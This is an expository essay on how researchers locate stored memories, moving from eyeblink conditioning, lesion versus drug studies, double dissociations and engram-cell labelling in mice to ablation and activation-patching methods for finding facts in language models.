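Thompson's task made the memory easier to locate than most. It had one cue and one movement, and the reflex let researchers check separately whether the animal could still make the movement. Researchers had also mapped most of the circuit before they tried to find where the memory was stored. They needed that map to know that the red nucleus came after the interpositus, and which fibres to block.

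A slight change in the task makes it depend on more of the brain. If the tone ends a quarter of a second before the puff, the animal has to link the two across the gap. Siegel, Taylor and colleagues (2015) found in *Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice* that mice then need part of the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala as well as the cerebellum. Without the gap, animals can learn even after losing the whole forebrain, according to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*. In the encyclopedia entry *Localization of Memory Traces*, which Krupa later revised, Thompson suggests that memories of facts and events may be much more widely distributed than learned movements.

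Facts in a language model resemble these more complicated memories. A model can use the location of the Eiffel Tower to answer a question, plan a trip or correct a false statement, and each use may involve different components. A researcher could make the problem more like eyeblink conditioning by training a model on one invented fact in one wording, with one correct answer. The researcher might then be able to locate the fact cleanly, but would have to repeat the experiment with other wordings and uses before concluding that the same weights store the fact for all of them.

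## Telling loss of the knowledge from other effects of the damage

If a radio starts to howl when someone removes a part, it doesn't follow that the part was there to suppress howling. The British psychologist Richard Gregory used this example in *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, to criticise a common inference in neurology, that if a patient develops a symptom after losing brain tissue, the tissue had been preventing it. Gregory objected that removing a part leaves a different system, in which each remaining part works in a new internal environment. He accepted that, very broadly, functions have places in the brain, but doubted that removing a place could show what it does.

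The same problem arises when damage takes an ability away. Removing a radio's power supply stops the music, although the power supply contains no music. Similarly, a lesion can make an animal fail a learned task by stopping intact tissue elsewhere from working.

Neurologists call this kind of remote failure diaschisis. Constantin von Monakow introduced the term in 1902, according to *A Discussion of a Case of Paradoxical Ipsilateral Hemiparesis in a Patient*, and thought function could return passively as the effect wore off. *Prevalence and Imaging Correlates of Cerebral Diaschisis After Ischemic Stroke* defines it as reduced activity, blood flow or metabolism in intact regions connected to the injured one. In the most common form, a stroke on one side of the brain leaves the opposite half of the cerebellum underactive. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers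 scan patients at different times after the stroke.

### Skills that survive a lesion but not a drug

Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) reports that destroying the motor cortex of trained rats had no discernible effect on the skill, even on the first day of testing after the operation.

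In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, however, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) switched off part of the same area with muscimol, and all five rats performed badly. The drug affected a much smaller volume of tissue than the lesions had. One of these rats later had a permanent lesion, and ten days afterwards it pressed the lever as well as before. Stimulating the motor cortex with light also disrupted the skill in five other rats, even though the light was too weak to move a resting paw.

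The lesions showed that the motor cortex neither stored the skill nor was essential for performing it, though a researcher who had used only the drug would probably have concluded that it did one or the other. The rats had no chance to practise between the operation and the test, and each rat's movements kept their individual form, so they had not relearned the task. But the rat experiments could not show what had gone wrong while the drug was active, because nobody had mapped the circuit for the skill.

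The circuit for birdsong was much better known. In zebra finches, an area called HVC controls the timing of the song and receives input from a smaller area called Nif. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. Five other birds received muscimol in Nif and sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. An injection just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug injected into Nif had probably not leaked into HVC.

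The researchers then recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of it, spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly distorted. By the second day the song was reliably back to normal, and by the third the pattern of HVC activity during singing had changed no more than recordings normally vary over a few days. Losing the input from Nif had temporarily disabled HVC. Simulated neurons that adjusted themselves to regain their usual level of activity recovered similarly, although other mechanisms could also explain the birds' recovery.

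Otchy and colleagues call a region permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at that moment but doesn't use any information from it. An instructive region supplies information or computation that the behaviour can't get elsewhere. For an adult finch's song, Nif appears to be permissive. The same region can play a different role in another task, and rats do need the motor cortex to learn the lever sequence.

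Lesions can also understate an area's role, because other circuits may take over. *Methods matter* describes two areas that can each direct a monkey's eye movements. Permanent damage to either causes only a temporary deficit, while damage to both causes a lasting one. A finding is therefore more convincing when a drug and a lesion give the same result, as they did in the eyeblink experiments.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

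The effects of damage can be misleading even in a system that neither adapts nor recovers. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in early home computers. They simulated all 3,510 transistors, removed one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still start each of three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

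Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two. Some of those 385 were necessary for just one game, and a researcher might mistake one for a "Donkey Kong transistor". Each transistor helps to perform some simple function, such as adding two numbers, and is not specific to any game. One game may happen to need that function in a situation that the others never reach.

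The removals that did no harm are also hard to interpret, because a different program might have needed those transistors. Jonas and Kording suggest that the experiment would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Their test recorded only whether a game started, but a more detailed measure of the same games would still have mixed many operations together.

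### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists commonly strengthen evidence from brain damage by looking for a double dissociation, in which two patients have opposite problems. Suppose one patient can no longer read abstract words such as "truth" but can still read concrete ones such as "table". The patient may have lost something specific to abstract words, or abstract words may just be harder, so that any damage affects them first. Difficulty becomes a much less likely explanation if a second patient can read abstract words but not concrete ones. Researchers have often taken such a pair of patients as evidence that the two abilities depend on separate modules.

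The microprocessor example shows why double dissociations should be interpreted cautiously. If removing one transistor stops only *Donkey Kong* and removing another stops only *Space Invaders*, the result is a double dissociation, even though the chip has no module for either game.

The psychologist David Plaut showed in 1995 that a network without separate modules for concrete and abstract words could also produce a double dissociation between them. *Commentary on Thomas* summarises his experiment. Plaut trained an artificial neural network to get from a word's spelling to its meaning, and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones. Feed-forward connections carried activity from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back, which helped the network settle into a complete meaning. Concrete words benefited more from the recurrent connections because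 they had more features to support one another. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete ones, although the network used both sets for both kinds of word.

Plaut's two sets of connections did have different roles, so the double dissociation reflected a real difference within the network. But it would be wrong to name those roles after the words that the damage impaired.

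Chance can produce the same pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single mechanism whose apparent double dissociations came from the two ends of a bell curve. For example, suppose 1,000 random lesions affect two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the tasks follows a bell curve. About 23 lesions will harm the first task more by at least two standard deviations, and about 23 will harm the second more by the same margin. Publishing one case from each end would present a convincing but meaningless double dissociation. Neurologists mostly see patients one at a time and tend to report the striking cases, but a researcher can make all 1,000 lesions in a language model and publish the whole curve.

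### Ways of ablating part of a language model

To ablate a component of a language model, a researcher has to put something in place of its output, and the choice can change the result. The output for a prompt *x* can be split into two parts:

*a*(*x*) = *μ* + *δ*(*x*)

*μ* is the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, and *δ*(*x*) is how far its output for prompt *x* is from that average.

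| Ablation | Replacement output | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Both *μ* and *δ*(*x*) |
| Mean | *μ* | Only *δ*(*x*) |
| Resample | *μ* + *δ*(*x*′), from another prompt *x*′ | *δ*(*x*), with another prompt's variation in its place |

Suppose a component adds 11 units along some direction for landmarks in Paris and 9 units for landmarks in Rome, so later layers receive about 10 units whatever the city. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, and the model may then fail on any prompt because its later layers receive a vector unlike any in training. A researcher who tested only the Eiffel Tower could easily mistake this failure for the loss of a fact. Mean ablation sets the output to 10, which removes the information about the city and does much less other damage, but 10 may never occur naturally. Resampling from a landmark in Rome sets the output to 9, a value that does occur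 naturally.

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that cutting a model down to the components needed for one task meant keeping more of them under zero ablation than under mean ablation.

Mean ablation can also miss a component that matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts. If all the prompts are about landmarks in Paris, the component's average output will still carry "Paris", so the ablation may have no effect.

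Even resampling can create an unnatural state, because it combines values from different prompts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case. If natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1, then (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are both possible. Copying the first coordinate of the first point into the second gives (0.9, 0.9), which is outside the circle, about 1.27 from its centre.

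Some models also contain "super weights", single numbers that the model needs to produce sensible text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms their importance in OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. Zeroing the largest weights in two other models had no effect, so super weights are not simply the largest ones. A model without its super weight no longer outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or any other fact, so the weight is necessary for recalling all of them. Yet a weight stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, far too few to encode all those facts. Restoring the weight brings the facts back, so the rest of the model must have held them throughout.

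### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers also use activation patching, in which they run a model on one prompt but replace part of its activity with activity from another prompt. If copying a component's activity from a run on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on one about the Colosseum makes the model answer "Paris", the component seems to carry information about the city. Subspace patching copies only the activity along one or more chosen directions. Researchers often find a direction by training it to change the answer as much as possible.

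Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a patch can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input *x* to its output *y* through three hidden units:

(*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃) = (*x*, 0, *x*)

*y* = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. The unit *h*₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ is zero for every input, though it would affect the output if it were not. Patching activity from the input 5 into a run on the input 1, along the direction that combines *h*₁ and *h*₂ equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, even though the patch did not change *h*₃. This happens because the patch converts part of the difference in *h*₁ into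 activity in *h*₂, which activates a dormant pathway to the output.

Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used sentences that introduce two people, Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model normally completes them with "Mary". They tried to make it prefer "John" by copying information about the order of the names. Patching all the hidden activity of one feed-forward block strengthened the preference for the right name by 8%, but patching a single direction within the block cut it by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the cut shrank to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check, cutting the preference by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A cut of more than 100% means that the average preference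 reversed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the check can reject a correct answer. They applied it to *h*₃, the unit in the small network that everyone agrees carries the input. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than before. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to its original length, and the patch then gives 5. But the misleading direction then gives 5 as well, so the check can't be used to distinguish the two in a network this small.

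Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because the patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with often about 85% in their own studies. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the answer in this task, so a component is important if patching it removes half of the model's preference, even if that patch alone rarely changes the answer. The contrast within the block is better evidence for their view, because one direction had a large effect although the block as a whole contributed almost nothing.

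The two groups also disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues think these patches reveal what a network's activity can do, which is a reasonable view if the aim is to control the model. But the patches can seriously mislead someone looking for stored knowledge. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights, so editing a layer could change a fact that the layer never stored.

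To study how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, so the researchers could tell when an intervention relied on one. They then trained directions to change whether a model said "he" or "she". When the hidden pathways drove single neurons outside their normal range, they supplied most of the effect in 81% to 100% of successful interventions. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on such abnormal activity, but in Qwen2.5-7B about 30% did in a grammar test that kept the search away from the directions that normally carry the information. The problem may be rare in ordinary use, but the detection method is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination of their activity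 is unusual.

### Dead salmon

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" spots in its brain. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and the researchers had deliberately tested each one without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise will give about 50 false positives.

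*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on the inner workings of AI models has a similar problem. In its example, researchers used a version of BERT, an older language model, with random weights instead of trained ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the network's activity. The classifier had some success, although the network had learned nothing. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, and a classifier can learn which vectors are associated with positive reviews.

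This is an easy case, because a correction for the number of tests removes the false result. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same analysis would find in a random network. Researchers can check for this by repeating the whole analysis on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results with those from the trained one. This works well for classifiers but is less useful for testing the ablation of a fact, since a random network can't name the tower's city even before the ablation. A better comparison for an ablation is other damage to the same trained model.

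### Controls for an ablation experiment

Suppose a researcher ablates 50 neurons and the probability of "Paris" after the Eiffel Tower prompt falls from 90% to 20%. The researcher should then ablate many random sets of 50 neurons in the same layer. If the chosen set were no different from 20 random sets, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of doing the most harm. The comparison should use new prompts, because neurons chosen for their effect on certain prompts will tend to look important on those prompts.

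The random sets should also match the chosen one in how active they are. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) compares ablating the direction under study with ablating random ones. But in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for only 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length. Removing it changes almost nothing, so nearly any direction the model uses would seem important by comparison. Random directions that carry about as much activity as the target give a fairer test.

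The researcher also needs to test unrelated abilities. If the model can no longer write ordinary sentences, the ablation may have damaged something like a super weight. If it writes well but can't answer where the Colosseum is, it may have lost a general ability to name cities. The model should have answered the comparison questions about as confidently as the target question before the ablation, since less confident answers may fail first.

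Using several kinds of ablation can narrow the explanation further. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation, then repeated its main experiments with mean ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a component's output. Resampling, which replaces the neurons' activity with their activity on another prompt, is a more specific test. If activity from a prompt about the Colosseum removes the answer "Paris" but activity from a prompt about the Louvre does not, the neurons probably carry information about the city.

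The finches recovered their songs in two days without practice, which suggests one more control. A model with fixed weights can't recover by itself, so its behavior after ablation is always like an animal's in the first minutes after a muscimol injection. A researcher could briefly train the damaged model on ordinary text that contains nothing about the Eiffel Tower or its location, while keeping the ablated neurons switched off. If the model then answers "Paris" again, and a copy that never learned the fact does not after the same training, the fact must have remained in the other weights.

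## Labelling, silencing and reactivating memory cells

A lesion or a drug affects every cell in a region, including cells unrelated to the memory under study. Neuroscientists can now mark the neurons that were active while a mouse learned something, then silence or activate those neurons days later while leaving most of the others alone. These experiments are good evidence that particular cells take part in particular memories, although researchers disagree about how much of a memory those cells hold.

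### How to label the cells

The method needs a gene that neurons switch on when they are active, a drug that determines when labelling can happen, and a protein that responds to light. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, combined them in these steps:

1. They bred mice whose neurons make an extra protein, called tTA, whenever they switch on *c-fos*, a gene that responds to strong activity.
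2. They injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. The virus carried the gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. A neuron can use this gene only if tTA attaches to a site beside it. They also implanted an optical fibre to deliver the light.
3. They fed the mice doxycycline, a drug that stops tTA from attaching, so no cells acquired the label.
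4. They removed the drug for two days and then gave the mice electric shocks in box B. Neurons that were active during this window made the light-sensitive protein.
5. They put the drug back in the food to end the labelling. The label lasted at least five days and was gone by day 30.
6. From the next day, they placed the mice in box A, in another room, where the mice had never received a shock. They switched the blue light on and off every three minutes and recorded how long the mice froze.

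Box A differed from box B in its floor, lighting, shape and smell. The mice had spent five days getting used to box A with the light flashing, and had hardly frozen. If they now froze only when the light was on, the light must have activated something that had changed since then.

The dentate gyrus suits this method because only about 2% to 4% of its main cells are active in any one place, and different places activate different sets.

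### Four lines of evidence

Josselyn and Tonegawa sort the evidence for engrams into four kinds, which answer different questions.

| Evidence | What the experimenter does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Labels cells during learning and checks whether they are active again during recall | Learning and recall involve some of the same cells |
| Silencing | Switches off or kills the labelled cells before a memory test | Recall needs those cells |
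| Artificial activation | Activates the labelled cells without the natural cue | Their activity is enough to produce the learned behaviour |
| Artificial creation | Makes an animal remember something that never happened | The experimenter understands enough of the process to produce a new memory |

Observation depends on comparing the overlap with chance. If 25% of the cells in a region carry the label and 20% are active during recall, 5% should be in both groups by chance alone. Tanaka, Pevzner and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical Representations Are Reinstated by the Hippocampus during Memory Retrieval*, divided the actual overlap by this figure:

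reactivation index = share both labelled and active / (share labelled × share active)

An overlap of 10% in the example would give an index of 2. In five mice whose labelled cells could work normally, the CA1 index had a correlation of 0.88 with how much each mouse froze.

A high index does not show that the cells cause recall, and overlap in a single region can be a poor guide to the strength of a memory. In *Hippocampal Memory Traces Are Differentially Modulated by Experience, Time, and Adult Neurogenesis*, Denny, Kheirbek and colleagues (2014) used X-rays to stop mice from growing new neurons in the dentate gyrus. After a single shock, these mice remembered the box less well than normal mice. Their overlap was lower in CA3 but normal in the dentate gyrus.

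### Recall by light

The table shows how much Liu and colleagues' mice froze in the harmless box while the light was on.

| Mice | Treatment | Freezing with the light on |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Label from fear training, light on one side of the brain | About 15% |
| 5 | The same, but with the drug removed for one day instead of two | About 25% |
| 6 | The same as the first group, but with virus and light on both sides | About 35% |
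| 12 | Label from box B without any shock | No increase |
| 12 | Fear training, but a label that does not respond to light | No increase |
| 5 | Label from another harmless box, followed by fear training in box B | No significant increase |

The mice that received no shock had about as many labelled cells as the trained mice, so activating that many cells in the dentate gyrus does not by itself cause freezing. The mice with the unresponsive label show that light and surgery were not the cause. The mice in the last group had a fear memory, but the light activated cells labelled when the mice were in a different place, and this did not bring the memory back.

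According to Liu and colleagues, a mouse usually freezes about 60% of the time when it returns to a box where it received shocks. Activating the memory with light therefore produced between a quarter and a little over half of the natural response. Labelling fewer irrelevant cells and activating both sides of the brain each increased freezing, so some of the shortfall was technical, but no group of mice had both improvements. The surroundings may also have reduced freezing, since the mouse could still see and smell a box it knew to be safe.

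A later study, *Dietary polyphenols enhance optogenetic recall of fear memory in hippocampal dentate gyrus*, used nearly the same design and again found that mice froze more with the light on. Mice without the light-sensitive protein showed no increase.

These experiments don't show that recall needs the labelled cells. Liu and colleagues point out that CA1 also receives information by a route that bypasses the dentate gyrus, and that this route might be enough for recall.

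### Silencing the labelled cells

To test whether recalling a fear memory requires particular cells, Tanaka and colleagues labelled CA1 cells during fear training with a protein that silences neurons under green light. Two days later they returned the mice to the same box and turned on the light. The six mice with silenced cells froze significantly less than three control groups of five or six mice each, which lacked the protein, the light or both.

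The problem from the previous section also applies here, since silencing part of the hippocampus might disrupt recall regardless of which cells the light affects. Tanaka and colleagues tested this using two similar boxes that normally activate many of the same CA1 cells. They labelled the cells active in one box and then trained the mice to fear the other. In five mice the labelled cells worked normally during training, and silencing them later impaired the memory. In nine others the researchers also silenced the labelled cells during training, so different cells had to take part in the new memory. Silencing the labelled cells again at the test did not impair the memory, although it affected a similar number of cells. However, only the nine mice had the light on during both training and the test, and this match may have helped them remember.

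The light also left total activity unchanged in most of the connected regions the researchers examined, but it reduced the activity of cells that had been active during training. This makes it less likely that the silencing had simply disabled those regions, as muscimol in Nif disabled the finches' HVC.

Denny and colleagues used a permanent label based on another activity gene, *Arc*, and injected the drug tamoxifen to start the labelling. They then kept the mice in the dark for three days to limit stray labelling. Two weeks after training, they put the mice back in the box they had learned to fear, used light to silence the labelled cells for three minutes, and then turned the light off. Silencing cells in the dentate gyrus reduced freezing (six to nine mice per group). Once the light was off, the mice froze about as much as the controls, so whatever stored the memory had survived.

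The result for CA3 was less consistent. With nine to twelve mice per group, silencing reduced freezing significantly in the first minute but not over the full three minutes. In a repeat with a different silencing protein, it reduced freezing over both periods. Silencing cells from an unrelated box had no significant effect in either region, but those groups had only about five mice each, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect.

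Killing the cells has a more lasting effect. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe an experiment on mice that had learned to fear a tone. Researchers killed amygdala cells that they had earlier made more likely to join the memory, and the mice stopped freezing at the tone but could still learn a new fear. Killing a similar number of other amygdala cells did not disrupt the memory.

### A memory of something that never happened

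Ramirez's *Implanting false memories* reports a 2013 experiment from the same laboratory as the work on recall by light. The researchers let mice explore box A, which was harmless, and labelled the active cells in the dentate gyrus. The next day they gave the mice shocks in box B while using light to reactivate the cells labelled in box A. When the mice returned to box A, with no light, they froze more than controls did, although they had never received a shock there. In a third box, C, they froze no more than usual. The experiment compared eight mice with six controls whose cells did not respond to light.

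In a second version, 11 mice explored both A and C before the shocks, but the light reactivated only the cells labelled in A. The mice later froze in A but not in C. Nine mice whose cells carried the same label but received no light during the shocks did not acquire the false fear, nor did 12 mice whose cells could not respond to light.

The natural and artificial memories also competed with each other. Mice that had received light during the shocks froze less in box B, where the shocks had happened, than mice that had not. According to Josselyn and Tonegawa, each memory was roughly half as strong as one from normal training. Psychologists see similar competition when an animal learns that a tone and a light together predict a shock.

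Here the mouse froze in response to a natural cue, the sight and smell of box A, rather than to light. The light had served only to link the box with the shock, so it is hard to explain the freezing as a reflex that the light set off.

The mice had, however, actually visited box A. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe a more complete case, in which researchers replaced both parts of the learning experience with stimulation. They stimulated a small cluster of the brain's smell inputs that normally responds to a certain odour, together with a pathway for either reward or aversion. When the mice later smelled the real odour, they approached or avoided it, depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated.

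### What the label includes and misses

*C-fos* and *Arc* are convenient signs of activity, but they respond mainly to strong bursts of firing, so a neuron can contribute to an experience without being labelled. Josselyn and Tonegawa describe work by Thomas McHugh's group, which labelled CA1 cells and also recorded their firing. Most of the labelled cells were place cells, but they made up only a minority of all place cells. The unlabelled place cells gave precise information about where the mouse was, while the labelled ones mainly distinguished one box from another. Studying only labelled cells would therefore miss much of what the hippocampus represents about a place.

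The share of labelled cells also differs between regions. *Engrams across diseases*, a 2025 review by Balmer, Guha and Poll, reports that after fear training about 15% of neurons in CA1 express *c-fos*, compared with 5% in the dentate gyrus and 2% in the basolateral amygdala. These figures don't necessarily mean that CA1 holds the largest part of the memory, because CA1 cells also become active again when an animal merely revisits a familiar place.

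The label also marks irrelevant cells. When Tanaka and colleagues removed the drug but did not train the mice, 11% of CA1 cells were still labelled, compared with 28% and 23% in two groups of trained mice. If the background rate was the same in all the mice, between 39% and 48% of the labelled cells in the trained groups would have been labelled without any fear training.

A shorter labelling window reduces this problem. With drugs, the window lasts hours or days. Balmer and colleagues describe newer methods that narrow it to seconds or minutes by labelling a cell only if it is active while light is shining on it. *Deconstruction of a Memory Engram Reveals Distinct Ensembles Recruited at Learning* describes an experiment that used such a method to label active CA1 cells with blue light during fear training. Yellow light later activated those cells and triggered recall. So recall by light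 does not depend on cells labelled in the hours before training.

Missing some cells does not undermine the positive results, because an incomplete set can still be enough to start or block recall. But it does mean that the label does not show where the engram ends. Balmer and colleagues add that the terms can hide this problem, because researchers usually say "engram cells" for cells identified by activity genes and "neuronal ensembles" for cells identified by recording their firing, and the two groups may overlap only partly.

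### Unnatural patterns of activity

As a mouse moves around a box, its place cells normally fire at different moments. Liu and colleagues flashed light 20 times a second, and each pulse made the labelled cells fire almost together. The brain may never produce such a pattern by itself. In 2026, Ramirez made this point about the whole field, telling the science journalist David Brzostowicki that artificial stimulation may not match how memory works in a normal brain.

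One reply is that healthy circuits downstream might turn a crude signal into a more normal one. Liu and colleagues found that stimulating the dentate gyrus with light activated about the same share of CA3 cells as a visit to the feared box. That fits the reply, but the cells may have been different ones or fired in a different order.

The pattern of firing matters in CA1. When Ramirez and colleagues repeated the false-memory experiment there, the mice did not acquire a false fear. The sets of cells for two different boxes overlapped by about 30% in CA1, compared with about 1% in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suggested that CA1 may rely more on when cells fire than on which cells fire.

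*Orchestrated ensemble activities constitute a hippocampal memory engram* reports that labelled CA1 cells can bring a memory back. The researchers labelled cells while mice explored a box and gave the shock a day later, when labelling was no longer possible, so the shock itself could not cause any cells to be labelled. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* notes that CA1 and the prefrontal cortex respond better to 4 pulses a second than to 20, so its researchers tried several frequencies in each region. Failure to trigger recall at one frequency is therefore weak evidence that a region has no part in the memory.

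The result also depends on how many cells the experimenter activates and for how long. Mark Mayford's group labelled active cells across much of the brain while mice explored one box, then used a drug to reactivate those cells for a longer period while the mice received shocks in a second box. According to Josselyn and Tonegawa, the mice later froze only when they were in the second box and the cells from the first were active again, as if they had learned to fear a mixture of the two boxes.

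### Freezing and the content of a memory

Freezing is easy to measure but is weak evidence of what a mouse remembers. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* lists many places where stimulation can make a rodent freeze, including the motor cortex, the sensory cortex and the periaqueductal gray, a part of the midbrain. The resulting freezing may involve a memory in some cases but not in others.

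The controls answer the simplest version of this objection. Light did not make mice freeze if they had never been shocked. In another experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe, researchers silenced CA1 during training, which prevented learning. Activating the labelled dentate gyrus cells afterwards did not cause freezing, so those cells have no ready-made connection that produces it.

Ramirez and colleagues also tested avoidance. They labelled cells while mice explored one of two connected chambers, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. When the mice could later choose between the two chambers, they avoided the one where the cells had been labelled. This avoidance is more specific than freezing, but it still doesn't show what the mice remembered about the chamber or the shock.

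The labelled cells may hold the content of the memory, or they may only start its recall, as a library catalogue card leads a reader to a book without containing its text. Some results fit the second possibility. When Tanaka and colleagues silenced labelled cells in CA1, cells in several cortical areas that had been active during training were less likely to become active again, so the CA1 cells might work as an index to information in the cortex. Liu and colleagues also think that the cells they activated in the dentate gyrus represented only the box, and that the fear depended on connections with the amygdala.

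If so, much of what the mouse learned may lie in the connections between cells. Josselyn and Tonegawa's review reports that a day after fear training, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus had stronger incoming synapses than unlabelled ones, and more of the small spines on which such synapses form. Between labelled cells in CA3 and CA1, the changes were greater when the memory was stronger, and a stronger memory involved more synapses but not more cells.

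Those findings are correlations, but one experiment intervened directly. Researchers shrank the synapses in a mouse's motor cortex that had grown while it learned a movement skill, and the mouse then got worse at that skill but not at a similar one. This is unusually direct evidence that particular synapses matter for a particular memory, though it may not hold for memories of places or events. Balmer and colleagues' 2025 review also lists changes in gene regulation and breaks and repairs in DNA among the processes that follow learning, so synapses may be only part of the lasting change.

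### Astrocytes

Nearly all of this work has been on neurons, partly because neuroscientists designed their tools for them. The brain also contains other types of cells, called glia. One type, astrocytes, influences how nearby neurons work. Brzostowicki (2026), in *Are parts of the memory trace found in the ‘astroengram?’*, reports a growing dispute over whether astrocytes store part of a memory or only help neurons use it.

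Marta Navarrete's group in Spain trained mice to associate a flash of light with sugar water from two dispensers, and the mice came to prefer one of them. In the nucleus accumbens, a region that processes reward, the researchers labelled the astrocytes that were active during learning. Reactivating these astrocytes strengthened the preference, and silencing them made the mice visit the dispensers more evenly. Benjamin Deneen's group reactivated astrocytes that had been active during fear training, and the mice froze in a room where they had never received a shock. Navarrete concludes that astrocytes are necessary and sufficient for memory.

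Jun Nagai, who also studies astrocytes, thinks it is too early to call them part of the engram. In 2025, his group found that fear training increased the number of adrenaline receptors on some astrocytes in the amygdala. The training did not switch on *c-fos* in astrocytes, but *c-fos* activity surged when the mice later recalled it. This suggests that astrocytes help control access to a memory, but it is less clear that they store one.

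Astrocytes might also affect emotion. When Ciaran Murphy-Royal's group reduced certain stress receptors on astrocytes in the amygdala, mice became bold enough to peer over the edge of a raised platform. If activating astrocytes makes a mouse generally more afraid, the mouse may freeze without remembering anything. Navarrete's sugar-water experiment is less open to this objection than the fear experiments, but a change in motivation could also strengthen an existing preference.

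A better test would be to activate the labelled astrocytes while silencing the labelled neurons. Murphy-Royal doubts that recall would occur, because the neurons drive the freezing. But a failure to recall would not rule out memory storage in astrocytes, since they could store something that a mouse can express only through neurons. The experiment is also technically difficult because neighbouring astrocytes pass calcium signals directly to one another, so activating a chosen group may activate others.

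The dispute is a useful warning for research on language models, even though they have no glia. A researcher who looks for a fact only in feed-forward neurons, because good tools exist for studying them, can't conclude that attention stores none of it.

### Selecting parts of a language model in the same way

A researcher can label what changes during learning much more completely in a language model than in a mouse. Suppose a model learns one invented fact, that the capital of Velmora is Tarn. The researcher can find every change by comparing the weights saved before and after training. Some changes will have nothing to do with the capital, because training on a sentence also adjusts how the model handles its style and wording. These changes resemble the cells that acquired a label without any fear training. The researcher can identify them by training a second copy of the model on a different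 fact in the same wording, a control like the one Nief and colleagues used.

Facts from a model's original training are much harder to isolate. The location of the Eiffel Tower, for example, appears in many training documents, among millions of unrelated sentences, so there is no short period in which the model learned that fact and little else.

To test whether the selected changes are necessary, the researcher can reverse only those changes in the trained model and check whether it loses the fact. To test whether they are sufficient, the researcher can copy them into the original model and check whether it gains the fact, much as Nief and colleagues did with larger components. The selected changes should pass both tests, because a super weight would pass only the test of necessity, and a patch through a dormant pathway would pass only the test of sufficiency.

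Neuroscientists have often silenced and reactivated memory cells in separate studies, with different labels or in different brain regions. Meissner-Bernard, Dembitskaya and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding of Odor Fear Memories in the Mouse Olfactory Cortex*, ran both tests on cells in the part of the cortex that processes smell. Silencing cells that were active during learning impaired the memory of a feared odour, and reactivating such cells had an effect like that of the odour.

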